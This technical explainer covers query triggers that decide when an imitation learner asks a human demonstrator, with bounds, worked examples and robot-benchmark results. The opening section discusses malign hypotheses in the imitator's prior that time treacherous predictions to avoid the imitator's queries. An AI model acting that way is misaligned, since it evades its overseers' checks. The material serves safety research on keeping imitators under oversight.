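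Let p₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁ the total for those that predict 1. The imitator doesn't rescale these weights, so their sum only ever falls. The rule is:

**take action 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε or p₁ = 0; take action 1 if p₁ > p₀ + ε or p₀ = 0; otherwise query**

Cohen explained why this is safe. If p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, the malign hypotheses don't have enough weight to have created the majority, so the imitator would also have chosen 0 without them.

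The number of queries follows in two steps. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, a query happens only if the two sides are almost equal, so her answer removes about half the weight. It takes about log₂(1/ε) such queries to bring the total down to around ε. After that, each query still removes at least one hypothesis, and each hypothesis weighs at least δ, so there can be at most about ε/δ more. Leaving out constant factors, the total is

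log(1/ε) + ε/δ

Suppose the malign hypotheses have a total weight of 1/1,024 and the true one has a weight of 1/102,400. The count is about 10 + 100, or 110 queries. In Christiano's case, the wrong hypotheses have almost all the weight, with ε = 1,023/1,024 and δ = 1/1,024, and the second term is 1,023, as expected. The rule shows that the slow phase is short if the malign hypotheses don't outweigh the true one by much, but it doesn't reduce the number of queries in cases like Christiano's.

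Christiano agreed that this settled how many queries are needed when the human is deterministic and the imitator keeps track of all its hypotheses. But he thought ε/δ might be enormous, with a significant probability of being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He reasoned that the imitator's prior might halve a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down, so a true hypothesis that needs 100 bits more than a malign one would get 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight. For models a trillion bits long, he wrote, a 100-bit difference wouldn't be surprising. He also pointed out that an efficient system probably runs one hypothesis most of the time, so comparing many could multiply the compute needed by the same ratio.

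Cohen expected a much smaller problem because he doubted that hypotheses would fail one at a time, at least early on. If the imitator's first observation is a paragraph of text, most wrong hypotheses will have predicted some other paragraph, and a single answer eliminates them together. Later in the process, he argued, many malign hypotheses would make their false predictions at the same moments, because some moments are much better opportunities than others. Christiano replied that a competent program would avoid moments when the imitator was going to query anyway, which would spread the false predictions out. Neither convinced the other, so it remained unsettled whether each query would eliminate about half of the remaining hypotheses or only one. Kosoy thought that a poor choice of prior would usually affect ε and δ in similar ways and leave their ratio manageable.

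### Extending the count to random humans

Kosoy listed determinism among her technical simplifications and was "pretty sure" that removing it was mostly a technical matter. The coin-flipping walker shows that this can't be done by adding more deterministic hypotheses. A deterministic hypothesis has to list 100 coin tosses to predict them correctly, and its share of the weight among all possible lists is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Each further toss halves that share, so δ halves with every walk, ε/δ doubles, and the bound soon exceeds the number of walks. To get a useful δ, the imitator needs hypotheses that assign probabilities, like those in Cohen and colleagues' paper.

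With such hypotheses, the steps of Kosoy's argument need replacing too. A malign hypothesis no longer has to predict a forbidden action outright. It can give a harmful action a probability of 2% when the true figure is 1%, and no single answer refutes it. Christiano expected that in this setting, where treachery can consist of small shifts in probability, the count would grow as

ε²/δ²

In the example above, where ε/δ is 100, that is on the order of 10,000 queries instead of 110. A square is plausible, since the margin trigger also needed about 1/m² answers to detect a preference of size m, but Christiano only said he expected the formula to hold and didn't derive it.

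Cohen doubted that the extension would be easy, though he presented this as a slightly different intuition and wasn't sure it would cause trouble. He worried that probabilities can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum. When the human and the hypotheses are deterministic, each prediction is either right or wrong, so errors that tend to zero must eventually be exactly zero, and their total is finite.

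Suppose the imitator sees every walk and starts with a uniform prior on the probability that the walker goes left. If she always goes the same way, a learner that assumes she is deterministic makes no errors after seeing her first choice. If she tosses a coin, the imitator's forecast after n walks is typically off by about 0.4/√n, which tends to zero. These gaps add up to about 80 over the first 10,000 walks and about 800 over the first million.

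## Triggers that respond only when hypotheses disagree

Once its hypotheses assign probabilities, an imitator can learn that the walker tosses a coin. A trigger can then ignore the unpredictability that all the hypotheses agree on and react only to the rest, which is the expected information gain:

**query if the expected information gain of one answer is at least τ**

Here τ is a threshold in nats, such as 0.01. An entropy trigger can fire forever, but under conditions set out below, this trigger makes only a limited number of queries, and the limit doesn't depend on how randomly the demonstrator acts.

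### Why the queries run out

The gain from a query is the expected fall in the entropy of the imitator's weights, so the limit follows in three steps:

1. The trigger fires only if the gain is at least τ, so each query lowers the entropy of the weights by at least τ on average.
2. Entropy can't fall below 0, so all the queries together can lower it by no more, on average, than the entropy of the prior.
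3. The expected number of queries therefore can't exceed the entropy of the prior divided by τ.

The bound applies to all the situations the imitator meets, combined. Steps where it acts by itself don't count towards the bound, because the imitator's weights don't change.

With 531,441 equally weighted hypotheses, the number in Cohen and colleagues' travel-agency simulation, the prior has an entropy of ln 531,441, or 13.2 nats. At τ = 0.01, the imitator makes at most about 1,320 queries on average. Doubling the number of hypotheses would add only 0.693 nats, or 69 queries, while halving τ would double the bound. The actual number of queries can be far smaller than the bound. In the hall with 1,024 possible cut-offs, the bound is 693 queries, but about 13 answers from a predictable walker are enough to identify the cut-off, because most of them provide much more than 0.01 nats of information.

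A single answer can raise the entropy of the imitator's weights on the hypotheses, although the average over the walker's possible answers has to fall. Suppose the imitator is 98.8% sure of "mostly left" over "mostly right", and under either hypothesis the walker takes the less likely side on 10% of her walks. If she now goes right, the imitator's confidence in "mostly left" drops to 90%, and the entropy rises from 0.066 to 0.325 nats.

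The bound also averages over demonstrators, as if the human were drawn at random from the imitator's prior. Some demonstrators may need many more queries, but those who need more than ten times the bound on average together have at most a tenth of the prior weight. For a particular demonstrator whose policy has prior weight w, the argument only limits the expected number of queries to the bound divided by w. With 531,441 equally weighted policies, that limit is about 700 million queries, which is too high to be useful in practice.

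### What the proof assumes

The limit on queries is guaranteed only if the true policy is among the hypotheses. Suppose the imitator has only the hypotheses "mostly left" and "mostly right", and the walker strictly alternates between the two sides. One side's lead over the other then switches between 0 and 1, so the expected information gain switches between 0.368 and 0.146 nats and the trigger fires on every visit. For walkers who fit one of the two hypotheses, the average number of queries is at most 69.

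The prior must also have finite entropy. If an imitator has one hypothesis for every infinite sequence of walks, its prior doesn't meet this condition, and its expected gain never falls.

Finally, the imitator has to compute its posterior exactly. Designers of large neural networks can't do this, so they usually train a few networks and treat them as samples from the posterior. Chance differences in training can keep these networks disagreeing however much data they share, and if their disagreement levels off above τ, the trigger never stops firing. Keller and colleagues point out that ensemble members also often converge to similar functions, so they may agree in places where none of them has learned anything.

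### 48 queries for a coin-flipper, 41 for a consistent walker

The bound doesn't cover an imitator that starts with a uniform prior on the walker's probability of going left, like the one in the section on entropy triggers. Cutting the range from 0 to 1 into N equal slices gives a prior entropy of ln N, which grows without limit as N increases.

The trigger still stops, because the gain at a single pillar shrinks with every answer. The gain is about 0.5/(n + 2) nats after n evenly split answers, and about 0.42/(n + 2) nats if all n answers are "left". The table gives the exact values for a coin-flipper whose answers split as evenly as possible and for a walker who always goes left.

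| Answers seen | Gain from the next answer, coin-flipper | Gain from the next answer, always left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.076 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| 40 | 0.0118 | 0.0101 |
| 41 | 0.0115 | 0.0098 |
| 48 | 0.0099 | – |

With τ = 0.01, the trigger stops after 48 queries for the coin-flipper and after 41 for the consistent walker. Any other sequence of answers stops it between 41 and 48 queries. Accidental stops, which affected one coin-flipper in seven under the entropy trigger, almost disappear, because a coin-flipper has almost no chance of giving the same answer 41 times in a row.

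The consistent walker gets ten times as many queries as under the entropy trigger, but the imitator goes right on one walk in 43 instead of one in six. The imitator's estimate of the coin-flipper's probability has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. A designer who wants a closer match can lower τ, and at τ = 0.005 the coin-flipper gets 98 queries.

The query counts depend heavily on the prior. The three-hypothesis imitator, which considers only "always left", "always right" and "fair coin", needs nine answers before it stops asking a walker who always goes left. It stops asking the coin-flipper sooner, after about three answers, because only "fair coin" is left once she has gone both ways. This prior has finite entropy, and its bound at τ = 0.01 is 110 queries.

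The prior also determines the number of queries at later pillars. The imitator makes another 41 to 48 queries at each new pillar if its hypotheses treat the walker's habit there as a separate unknown, and none if they treat her habit as the same at all pillars. Neither assumption is safe in general, since she may have a reason to keep left at one pillar.

### The lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives

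In Christiano's case, an information-gain trigger would ignore the one unlikely hypothesis that predicts the safe action. Cohen and colleagues use a rule that gives every plausible hypothesis a veto. At each step, their imitator does the following:

1. It ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. α is a small number that the designer chooses.
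2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives to that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and with whatever probability is left over it queries the demonstrator.

If the only remaining hypothesis is "fair coin", the lowest probabilities are ½ for left and ½ for right. They add up to 1, so the probability of a query is 0. The same holds for any number of hypotheses that all predict a fair coin flip at this pillar, even if they disagree about what the walker does elsewhere. Randomness therefore causes no queries when the hypotheses agree on it. If one remaining hypothesis is "always left" and another is "always right", both lowest probabilities are 0 and the imitator is certain to query.

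The table compares this rule with information gain for pairs of equally weighted hypotheses. The forecast for "left" is ½ in every row.

| Probability of "left" under the two hypotheses | Expected information gain (nats) | Chance of a query under the lowest-probability rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.368 | 80% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.020 | 20% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.005 | 10% |
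| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

Both measures are zero only when the hypotheses agree. As the hypotheses converge, the information gain shrinks with the square of their difference, while the lowest-probability rule's chance of querying shrinks in proportion to the difference. If two hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, an information-gain trigger with τ = 0.01 would no longer query, but the lowest-probability rule would still query on one visit in ten.

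At the pillar, the imitator queries less as the evidence rules out hypotheses. On the first visit, with three hypotheses, it is certain to query. If the walker goes left, "always right" drops out, and the lowest probabilities the remaining hypotheses assign are ½ for left and 0 for right. The imitator then goes left half the time and queries the other half. Once she answers "right", only "fair coin" remains and the queries end. If she keeps answering "left", "fair coin" loses half its weight relative to "always left" each time. With α = 0.01, it drops out after seven answers, and the imitator then goes left without asking.

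As long as the true policy is among the kept hypotheses, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never takes an action that she would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays among the kept hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. With 531,441 equally weighted hypotheses and α = 10⁻⁸, this bound is about 99.5%. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, which the designer has to estimate because nobody knows in advance which hypothesis is true. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses, which can only lower the minimum probability they assign to each action and so increase querying.

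The imitator doesn't reproduce the walker's probabilities exactly while hypotheses still disagree. Suppose she chooses left or right by flipping a fair coin, and the kept hypotheses give "left" a probability of 0.5 and 0.6. The imitator uses the lowest probability given to each action, so it goes left on 50% of visits, goes right on 40%, and queries her on the remaining 10%. Half of her answers are "left", so together they go left 55% of the time. The error can't exceed the chance of a query, so it shrinks toward zero as queries become rarer.

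### Comparing velocity fields

Neither trigger works directly for a large robot policy, because nobody can list its hypotheses or compute their weights. Römer and colleagues instead estimate the information gain from a few trained networks. Their method applies to controllers that generate actions by *flow matching*. Like a diffusion policy, these controllers start from random noise, but they learn a *velocity field*, which gives a direction and a speed for every point at every stage of generation. They follow this field to an action in about ten steps. For the coin-flipping walker, a well-trained field carries half of the starting points to −1 and the other half to +1.

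Römer and colleagues treat each trained network as one hypothesis and write the information gain as the average KL divergence between each network's predictive distribution and the mixture of all of them. The mixture is awkward to evaluate, so they compare the networks in pairs instead. The average KL divergence over all pairs is never smaller than the information gain, so it serves as an upper bound.

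They then express the KL divergence between two networks through their velocity fields. Both networks start from the same noise, so at the start their distributions are identical and the divergence is 0. As the points move, the two distributions drift apart. Römer and colleagues prove that the rate of drift depends only on how much the two velocities differ at the points that the first network reaches. If s is the fraction of the generation completed, from 0 to 1, then

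**KL divergence = ∫ s/(1 − s) × average squared difference between the velocities ds**

The proof uses the fact that probability is conserved and a known formula linking the velocity at a point to the slope of the log-probability there. In practice, the program generates a small batch of actions with one network, evaluates the other network's velocity at each intermediate point, and adds up the weighted squared differences between the two velocities. It then swaps the networks' roles and averages the two results. Römer and colleagues call this average *velocity-field disagreement*.

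At the pillar, two networks that have both learned that the walker goes left or right with equal probability have the same velocity field. Their disagreement is therefore 0 on every visit, even though the actions they sample differ half the time. If one network has learned "always left" and the other "always right", their fields point in opposite directions, so the disagreement is large. The variance of single draws couldn't distinguish these two cases.

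The score can be much larger than the information gain, though, so the bound on queries doesn't apply to it. Suppose the "left" network steers to −1 and the "right" network to +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The KL divergence between them is 200 nats, but the information gain between two equally weighted hypotheses is at most 0.693 nats. The score can still be used to rank situations, but dividing a prior entropy by a threshold on the score doesn't give a maximum number of queries.

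The score also gives no extra weight to disagreement about which side to choose. Two networks that give "left" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with the same narrow peaks, have a divergence of 0.08 nats. If they agree on an even split but one network's peaks are four centimetres from the other's, the divergence is also 0.08. Information gain has the same property, since it counts every detectable difference between hypotheses, whether or not the difference matters.

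### How well velocity-field disagreement works

Training several large robot models from scratch would cost too much, so Römer and colleagues took one pre-trained model and fine-tuned it twice on the same data in different random orders. They tested the score on LIBERO-Long, ten long simulated household tasks. For each task, they compared the model's average uncertainty, computed before it started to move, with how often it then succeeded. The table gives the rank correlation, with the sign set so that 1 means success always falls as uncertainty rises.

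| Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Entropy of a Gaussian fitted to the networks' actions from shared noise | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Average distance between the networks' sampled actions | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Entropy of one network's sampled plans | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |

The columns are three robot models of different sizes. The ordering matches what the pillar example suggests. The last two scores depend on how sampled actions vary, so they stay high even if both networks have learned that the walker chooses by coin flip. For the second score, both networks start from the same noise, so identical networks produce identical actions and the score is at its minimum.

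Römer and colleagues also used the disagreement to decide which demonstrations to collect. In theory, the imitator should update its posterior after every demonstration, but retraining a large model that often isn't practical, so they request demonstrations in batches of five or ten. If a whole batch went to the task with the highest disagreement, a simple task could get many more demonstrations than it needs. Their method therefore picks tasks at random, favoring those with higher disagreement, and requests a demonstration from the most uncertain starting position in each. With SmolVLA, this took 50% fewer demonstrations than random selection to reach the same success rate, and 22% fewer than the same method with the fitted-Gaussian score.

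As an alarm during execution, the disagreement had an average balanced accuracy of 0.72 over two simulated benchmarks and a real robot, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative and 0.61 for the entropy of sampled plans. One of the benchmarks, Push-T, is relevant here because its demonstrations solve the task in many different ways and its test situations are of the same kind as the training ones. The disagreement scored 0.64 there and the entropy 0.55. This gap is in the expected direction but within a few standard deviations of chance. The alarm threshold was the 90th percentile of the highest scores in successful runs, so a designer who used it to call a human would still face the problems with percentile thresholds described earlier.

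Running a second network also added 89 milliseconds to the 170 the controller normally needs for each plan. Römer and colleagues found that they could avoid training the second network by adding random noise to the weights of the first. This lowered balanced accuracy on the real robot from 0.73 to 0.68, while using four networks raised it to 0.78.

### Kernel-variance heads

Keller and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single policy by measuring how close the current situation is to the training demonstrations. They use the policy's *embedding* of the situation, a list of numbers that the network computes on its way to an action. Two embeddings have a similarity of 1 if they are identical, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart. A small add-on, the *kernel-variance head*, calculates the uncertainty that a Gaussian process (a standard statistical model) would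 assign to an unknown function at the current embedding, given noisy observations of that function at all the demonstration embeddings. The calculation uses only the embeddings, so the head needs no training and ignores which actions the demonstrators took.

If the imitator has seen n demonstrations at exactly the same point, and none nearby, the formula reduces to

**score = λ / (n + λ)**

where λ stands for the assumed noise in each observation. With no demonstrations the score is 1. As with the coverage test described earlier, the walker's coin toss can't keep such a score high.

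But the score falls much too fast for an imitator that has to learn her probabilities. Keller and colleagues set λ to 0.001 in one version of the head and 0.01 in another, so a single walk lowers the score from 1 to 0.01 or less. Under the uniform prior, the expected information gain only falls from 0.193 to 0.137 nats after one walk. A λ of 1 would make the score fall as 1/(n + 1), much like the information gain at the pillar, though nobody has tested whether that would help in practice. The low settings made sense for their experiments, which aimed to cover many situations with few demonstrations.

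One experiment compared two heads with velocity-field disagreement in the same simulator. The *context head* takes input from the part of SmolVLA that processes images and instructions, and the *decoder head* takes input from the part that produces actions. After 75 requests for demonstrations, the policy succeeded on 65.7% of runs with the context head, 61.8% with the decoder head, 61.9% with velocity-field disagreement and 54.7% with random requests. With three repetitions of each, the differences between the three uncertainty scores are too small to rank them. All 75 requests from either head returned a demonstration the policy hadn't seen, compared with about 69 for the disagreement score. Because the disagreement score's other requests returned repeats, the results can't show which score picks better among new demonstrations.

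The context head's main advantage is that it takes less computation. Over the whole experiment, it needed about 15 minutes of processor time, while the disagreement score needed about 15 hours, most of it for training the second policy.

### What the tests reward

Keller and colleagues show that, on these tasks, a high correlation between uncertainty and failure mostly reflects how many demonstrations each task has, so it is weak evidence that a score detects ignorance. They ranked the ten tasks by the number of demonstrations alone, which isn't an uncertainty estimate and would give no information about a new task. This ranking's correlation with success was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the context head and 0.75 for both the decoder head and velocity-field disagreement. At the start of the experiment, the training data covered only three of the ten tasks. The policy succeeded on 70% to 88%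 of runs in those three and almost always failed the other seven, so any score that separated the two groups correlated strongly with success.

The entropy of one policy's sampled plans can't represent uncertainty about which policy is right, but it still passes this test to some extent. At the start, the policy's plans happened to scatter more widely on the tasks without demonstrations, and the entropy ranked the tasks by their number of demonstrations with a correlation of 0.64. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, this correlation had fallen to 0.21, compared with 0.82 for velocity-field disagreement. This is moderately good evidence that the disagreement tracks missing data rather than the spread of good actions. A designer who tested an entropy trigger only at the start could have mistaken it for a measure of ignorance.

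Within a single task, there was much less information for predicting failure. Keller and colleagues measured how often a starting position where the policy failed had a higher score than one where it succeeded, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened 61% of the time with the decoder head and 55% with velocity-field disagreement. The task's starting positions were all fairly similar, and 44% of the variation in outcomes came from repeated runs of the same position, which no score computed beforehand could predict.

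To get more variation, the experiment changed the inputs, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out a camera, and used the scores to decide which cases to hand to a stronger policy. On a scale where 0 is a random choice and 1 is the best choice in hindsight, the decoder head reached 0.46 and the other two scores reached 0.40. The changes didn't affect which actions were correct, so the experiment varied how familiar a situation was but not how many good actions it offered. It therefore can't show whether a score confuses the two.

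A direct test would vary both the model's familiarity with the pillar and the walker's randomness. At both familiar and unfamiliar pillars, some walkers would always go left and others would toss a coin to pick a side. A score that measures ignorance should be higher at the unfamiliar pillars and the same for both kinds of walker.

A small experiment by Römer and colleagues comes close to testing whether disagreement between networks reflects ignorance rather than a demonstrator's choices. They trained five networks on artificial data in which every input had two equally likely clusters of outputs, with training inputs only from a ring around the origin. The networks disagreed little on the ring and much more far from it, in a pattern that resembled their actual error. A score that confused choice with ignorance should have been high on the ring as well. But every input had two clusters,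 so the experiment has no predictable demonstrator for comparison.

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, include that comparison for a different kind of score. They measure how much the path from noise to action bends, which takes no extra computation because the controller already computes the path. If only one action is possible, a perfect path is straight. In their illustrations, the path bends when the training data contain several valid actions, because the controller has to pick one, and it bends sharply when the input is unlike anything in training. Rao and colleagues define certainty as producing the same action whatever the starting noise, so a network that has learned the walker's coin toss perfectly still counts as uncertain.

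Across four robot models and a toy model, the bending had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.83 with the spread of repeatedly sampled plans. The correlation was highest on a task where a robot must get past six obstacles, which is close to the pillar example. The bending may well be useful as an alarm for failures, but as a trigger for queries it would have the same flaw as the entropy trigger. It could still help alongside a disagreement score. High bending with low disagreement would suggest a familiar choice between good options, while high values of both would suggest that the model lacks knowledge.

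### Questions with several right answers

The same difficulty arises with language models when a question has more than one right answer. If a model is asked for a prime number below ten and gives each of the four correct answers equal probability, its entropy is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. If it is asked for the capital of Australia and is evenly uncertain between Canberra and Sydney, its entropy is only 0.693 nats. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, because 2, 3, 5 and 7 mean different things. An information-gain score would separate the two questions if its hypotheses agreed on the even split between primes and disagreed about the capital.

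Most scores in use don't respond only to disagreement between hypotheses. Römer and colleagues review common measures for language models, including the entropy over the next word and the improbability of a text under the model, and conclude that they mainly capture ambiguity in the data. They applied two of these measures to the language component of SmolVLA and compared them with success on the robot tasks. The correlation was 0.10 for the entropy of its next-word predictions and −0.04 for the improbability of the instruction. Keller and colleagues repeated the comparison and found −0.09 and −0.14. Both measures describe how predictable the robot's input text is, so these results are little evidence about how language models handle questions with several right answers. They do show that an uncertainty score from a language model can be nearly unrelated to whether the system knows what to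 do.

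## How little one sampled action reveals

A trigger based on disagreement does eventually stop querying a random demonstrator, but this can take a great many queries, because each one returns a single action rather than the probabilities of the possible actions. When the fair-coin walker passes on the left, the imitator learns that she sometimes goes left, but almost nothing about whether she does so on 50% or 51% of her walks.

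Some theories of asking for help assume a more informative answer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can consult a mentor while trying to keep the overall chance of a catastrophe low. The mentor's policy gives one action for each input, so a single query reveals everything the mentor would do there. The agent can also assume that this action is probably safe for similar inputs. With a random demonstrator, the first query at a pillar reveals very little even about what the demonstrator might do at that same pillar.

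### Evidence per answer

Because each answer multiplies the odds between two hypotheses, it adds to the logarithm of the odds, on average by the KL divergence of the true hypothesis against the false one. The imitator therefore needs roughly this many answers:

**queries needed ≈ ln(required odds) / KL divergence per answer**

The strength of evidence an imitator needs depends on its prior. If it initially assigns the false hypothesis 1,000 times the probability of the true one, it needs evidence favoring the true one by a million to one to end up with odds of 1,000 to 1 for the true one.

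| True probability of "left" | False hypothesis | KL divergence per answer (nats) | Required odds | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | infinite | any | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.231 | 10¹⁴ | about 140 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.0002 | 1,000 | about 34,500 |

The first row is the undecided imitator's case, which a single walk settles. In the second row, each answer either doubles or halves the odds. Reaching odds of 10¹⁴ takes 47 more answers in the right direction than in the wrong one. That lead grows by one for every three answers on average, so reaching it takes about 141 answers on average.

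In the third row, a walk to the right multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 1.020, and a walk to the left multiplies them by 0.980. She goes each way equally often, so the two effects almost cancel, leaving an average of only 0.0002 nats of evidence per answer. Near an even split, this average is about 2d², where d is the difference between the two probabilities. Halving d cuts the evidence to a quarter, because each answer has half the effect and the two effects come closer to cancelling.

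The rule gives an average, and single runs vary a lot. After 34,500 answers, the evidence still favours the false hypothesis about 3% of the time, so it is better to keep asking until the odds reach the target than to fix the number of queries in advance. With a fixed number and an error rate of one in a thousand, telling 0.50 from 0.51 would take about 95,000 answers. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) proves general limits on this fixed number, which here come to 31,000 and 124,000.

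The rule also fails for rare actions. Suppose the walker either never goes right or goes right on 5% of her walks. If she never does, each walk to the left adds 0.051 nats of evidence, and reaching odds of 1,000 takes about 135 walks. If she sometimes does, the first walk to the right refutes "never", so the KL divergence is infinite and the rule gives a single query. But on average it takes 20 walks before she first goes right.

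*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) gives a replacement for the rule. If both hypotheses start with equal weight, the number of samples needed is proportional to ln(1/error) divided by the squared *Hellinger distance*, a measure of difference between distributions that stays finite in such cases. With unequal weights, the number also depends on which hypothesis starts out less likely. Suppose the imitator accepts an error of a tenth of the unlikely hypothesis's prior weight. If "never right" is unlikely, the number of walks needed grows with the logarithm of the prior odds against it. If "sometimes right" is unlikely, the number stays near 1 divided by her rate of going right, however small the prior weight, because the imitator only has to wait long enough to see a walk to the right.

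### Fifty options

The demonstrator has only two ways around the pillar. With K options, the imitator has K − 1 separate probabilities to learn, and each of the demonstrator's answers still shows only one choice.

Suppose the imitator treats the probabilities of the K options as unrelated unknowns. After n answers, its estimate of an option with true probability p is typically off by √(p(1 − p)/n). The expected information gain from the next answer is about half the sum, over all options, of the squared error divided by p. Each option contributes (1 − p)/(2n), and since the probabilities add up to 1, the total is

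**expected information gain ≈ (K − 1) / (2n)**

For two options, the gain is 1/(2n), which falls to 0.01 after 50 answers, close to the 48 in the exact calculation for the coin-flipper. If the woman at the travel agency has a client who likes 50 restaurants equally and picks one at random each night, the gain is 49/(2n). It takes about 2,450 queries, or nearly seven years at one restaurant a night, to fall below 0.01.

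The formula assumes that every option has come up several times, so it overstates the gain for a demonstrator who sticks to a few favourites. *Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies a prior for this case, under which most options are expected to be rare. It conjectures that the total information in n answers grows no faster than ln K × ln n, where K is the number of options, and its simulations are consistent with this. If so, the gain per answer would still fall as 1/n but would rise only with the logarithm of K.

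Good assumptions about how the options are related also reduce the number of answers needed. In Cohen and colleagues' example, the woman's message to the booking team consists of four yes-or-no choices, so there are 16 possible messages. An imitator that treats the messages as unrelated needs about 750 answers per client before the gain falls below 0.01. One that assumes she makes the four choices independently has four probabilities to learn instead of 15, and needs about 200 answers.

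### Why the bound is on cubes

The lowest-probability rule, which queries with whatever probability the plausible hypotheses can't agree on, runs into the same shortage of evidence, and its guarantee has an unusual form as a result. Let θ be the probability of a query at a given step. The argument goes as follows:

1. If the imitator queries with probability θ, some of its plausible hypotheses differ by about θ in the probabilities they give to her next action.
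2. An answer then carries evidence of order θ² against the hypotheses that are wrong.
3. An answer arrives only with probability θ, so the expected evidence per step is of order θ³.
4. The imitator needs only a limited amount of evidence before it drops the wrong hypotheses, so the sum of θ³ over all steps is limited.

Suppose the walker at the pillar tosses a fair coin, and the imitator gives one false hypothesis the same prior weight as "fair coin". The imitator drops the false hypothesis when the odds against it reach 10¹⁴ to 1.

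| False hypothesis's probability of "left" | Queries before the imitator drops it | Visits to the pillar | Sum of θ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 16 |
| 0.51 | 161,000 | 16 million | 16 |
| 0.501 | 16 million | 16 billion | 16 |

The number of queries rises a hundredfold with each row, but the sum of the cubes stays the same. Unlike a bound on the number of queries, a bound on the sum doesn't have to allow for arbitrarily small differences between hypotheses.

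The first theorem of Cohen and colleagues, which they call Limited Querying, is

**expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ A × (1/α³) × (24/w + 12)**

Here A is the number of possible actions, α is the cut-off from the previous section, and w is the true policy's prior weight, also from that section. The proof starts with a learner that sees all the demonstrator's actions, and shows that the sum of θ² is finite. The imitator sees an action only when it queries, which contributes the third factor of θ.

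Under the theorem, the imitator can keep querying forever, but the expected share of steps with a query must shrink towards zero. If S is the bound on the sum of cubes, the expected number of queries in the first t steps is at most S^(1/3) × t^(2/3). With S = 1,000, the expected number is at most 100,000 in the first million steps (10%) and 10 million in the first billion (1%).

In the earlier design from *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a human mentor takes over for a whole episode with a probability p of at most η times the expected information gain, where η is a constant. The expected gain from each episode is then at least p²/η. The total gain can't exceed the entropy of the prior, so the sum of p² is finite. That allows at most about √t takeovers in t episodes, fewer than the t^(2/3) of the other rule. But the better bound comes partly from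 not asking about small differences, because information gain shrinks faster than the disagreement itself.

### The travel agency in numbers

Cohen and colleagues simulated the travel agency to see how many queries the rule makes in practice. The agency has three clients. On each night that a client needs a restaurant, the woman tells the booking team whether it should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and an Instagram-friendly look. For each client and feature, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 12 probabilities with three possible values each, so the imitator has 3¹², or 531,441, hypotheses.

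A client quits once some other set of four probabilities makes the recommendations so far more than 100 times as likely as the client's own set does. The clients therefore do the same calculation as the imitator. If someone recommends starred restaurants to a client two nights in three instead of one night in three, the client needs about 20 recommendations to notice.

The simulation ran for 32,768 steps with α = 10⁻¹⁴. At this α, the chance that the imitator ever drops the true policy is at most about 5 in a billion. Over 20 runs, the imitator averaged 486.75 ± 52.63 queries, and no client ever quit. At the frequencies given in the paper, about 12,300 of the steps involve a client, so the woman made about 4% of the recommendations herself.

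The rule for evidence per answer gives nearly this number. Telling 1/3 from 2/3 at odds of 10¹⁴ takes about 140 answers per client, or 420 for three clients. The actual figure is probably a little higher because the imitator keeps querying about each client until it has settled the slowest of the four choices.

The paper gives the imitator's posterior after 1,000 steps of one run. The weights show that the imitator had received 44 answers about the second client by then. In all 44, the woman had asked for a Michelin star and an Instagrammable setting. The imitator strongly favoured the correct probabilities for the other two choices, 2/3 for vegetarian options and 1/3 for local specialities.

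The paper then considers one message for this client, a starred and Instagrammable restaurant without many vegetarian options or unfamiliar specialities. The woman sends it with probability 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1 = 0.222. Another hypothesis differs from the truth only on local specialities, where it has 2/3 instead of 1/3, so it gives the message a probability of 0.111. The odds against this hypothesis were already 4 million to 1, but the imitator ignores a hypothesis only when the odds against it reach about 10¹⁴ to 1. Because the imitator sends each message by itself with the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it, it sent this one with probability 0.111, half the true value. These lowest probabilities add up to 10/27 over all 16 messages, so the imitator still asked the woman on about 63% of this client's nights.

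Most of these queries had almost no effect on how it would act, because its estimate of her habits was already accurate by any ordinary standard. They were needed because α was very small. By the same rule, separating 1/3 from 2/3 would take about 80 answers instead of 140 with α = 10⁻⁸, the value with the 99.5% guarantee in the previous section.

With 17 actions (the 16 messages and doing nothing), the theorem's bound is 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12), or about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is far above anything in the simulation. The sum of cubes can't be larger than the sum of the query probabilities, which was about 487. Even if the imitator queried on every step, the sum of cubes would be only 32,768, so the theorem doesn't rule out any behavior on this time scale.

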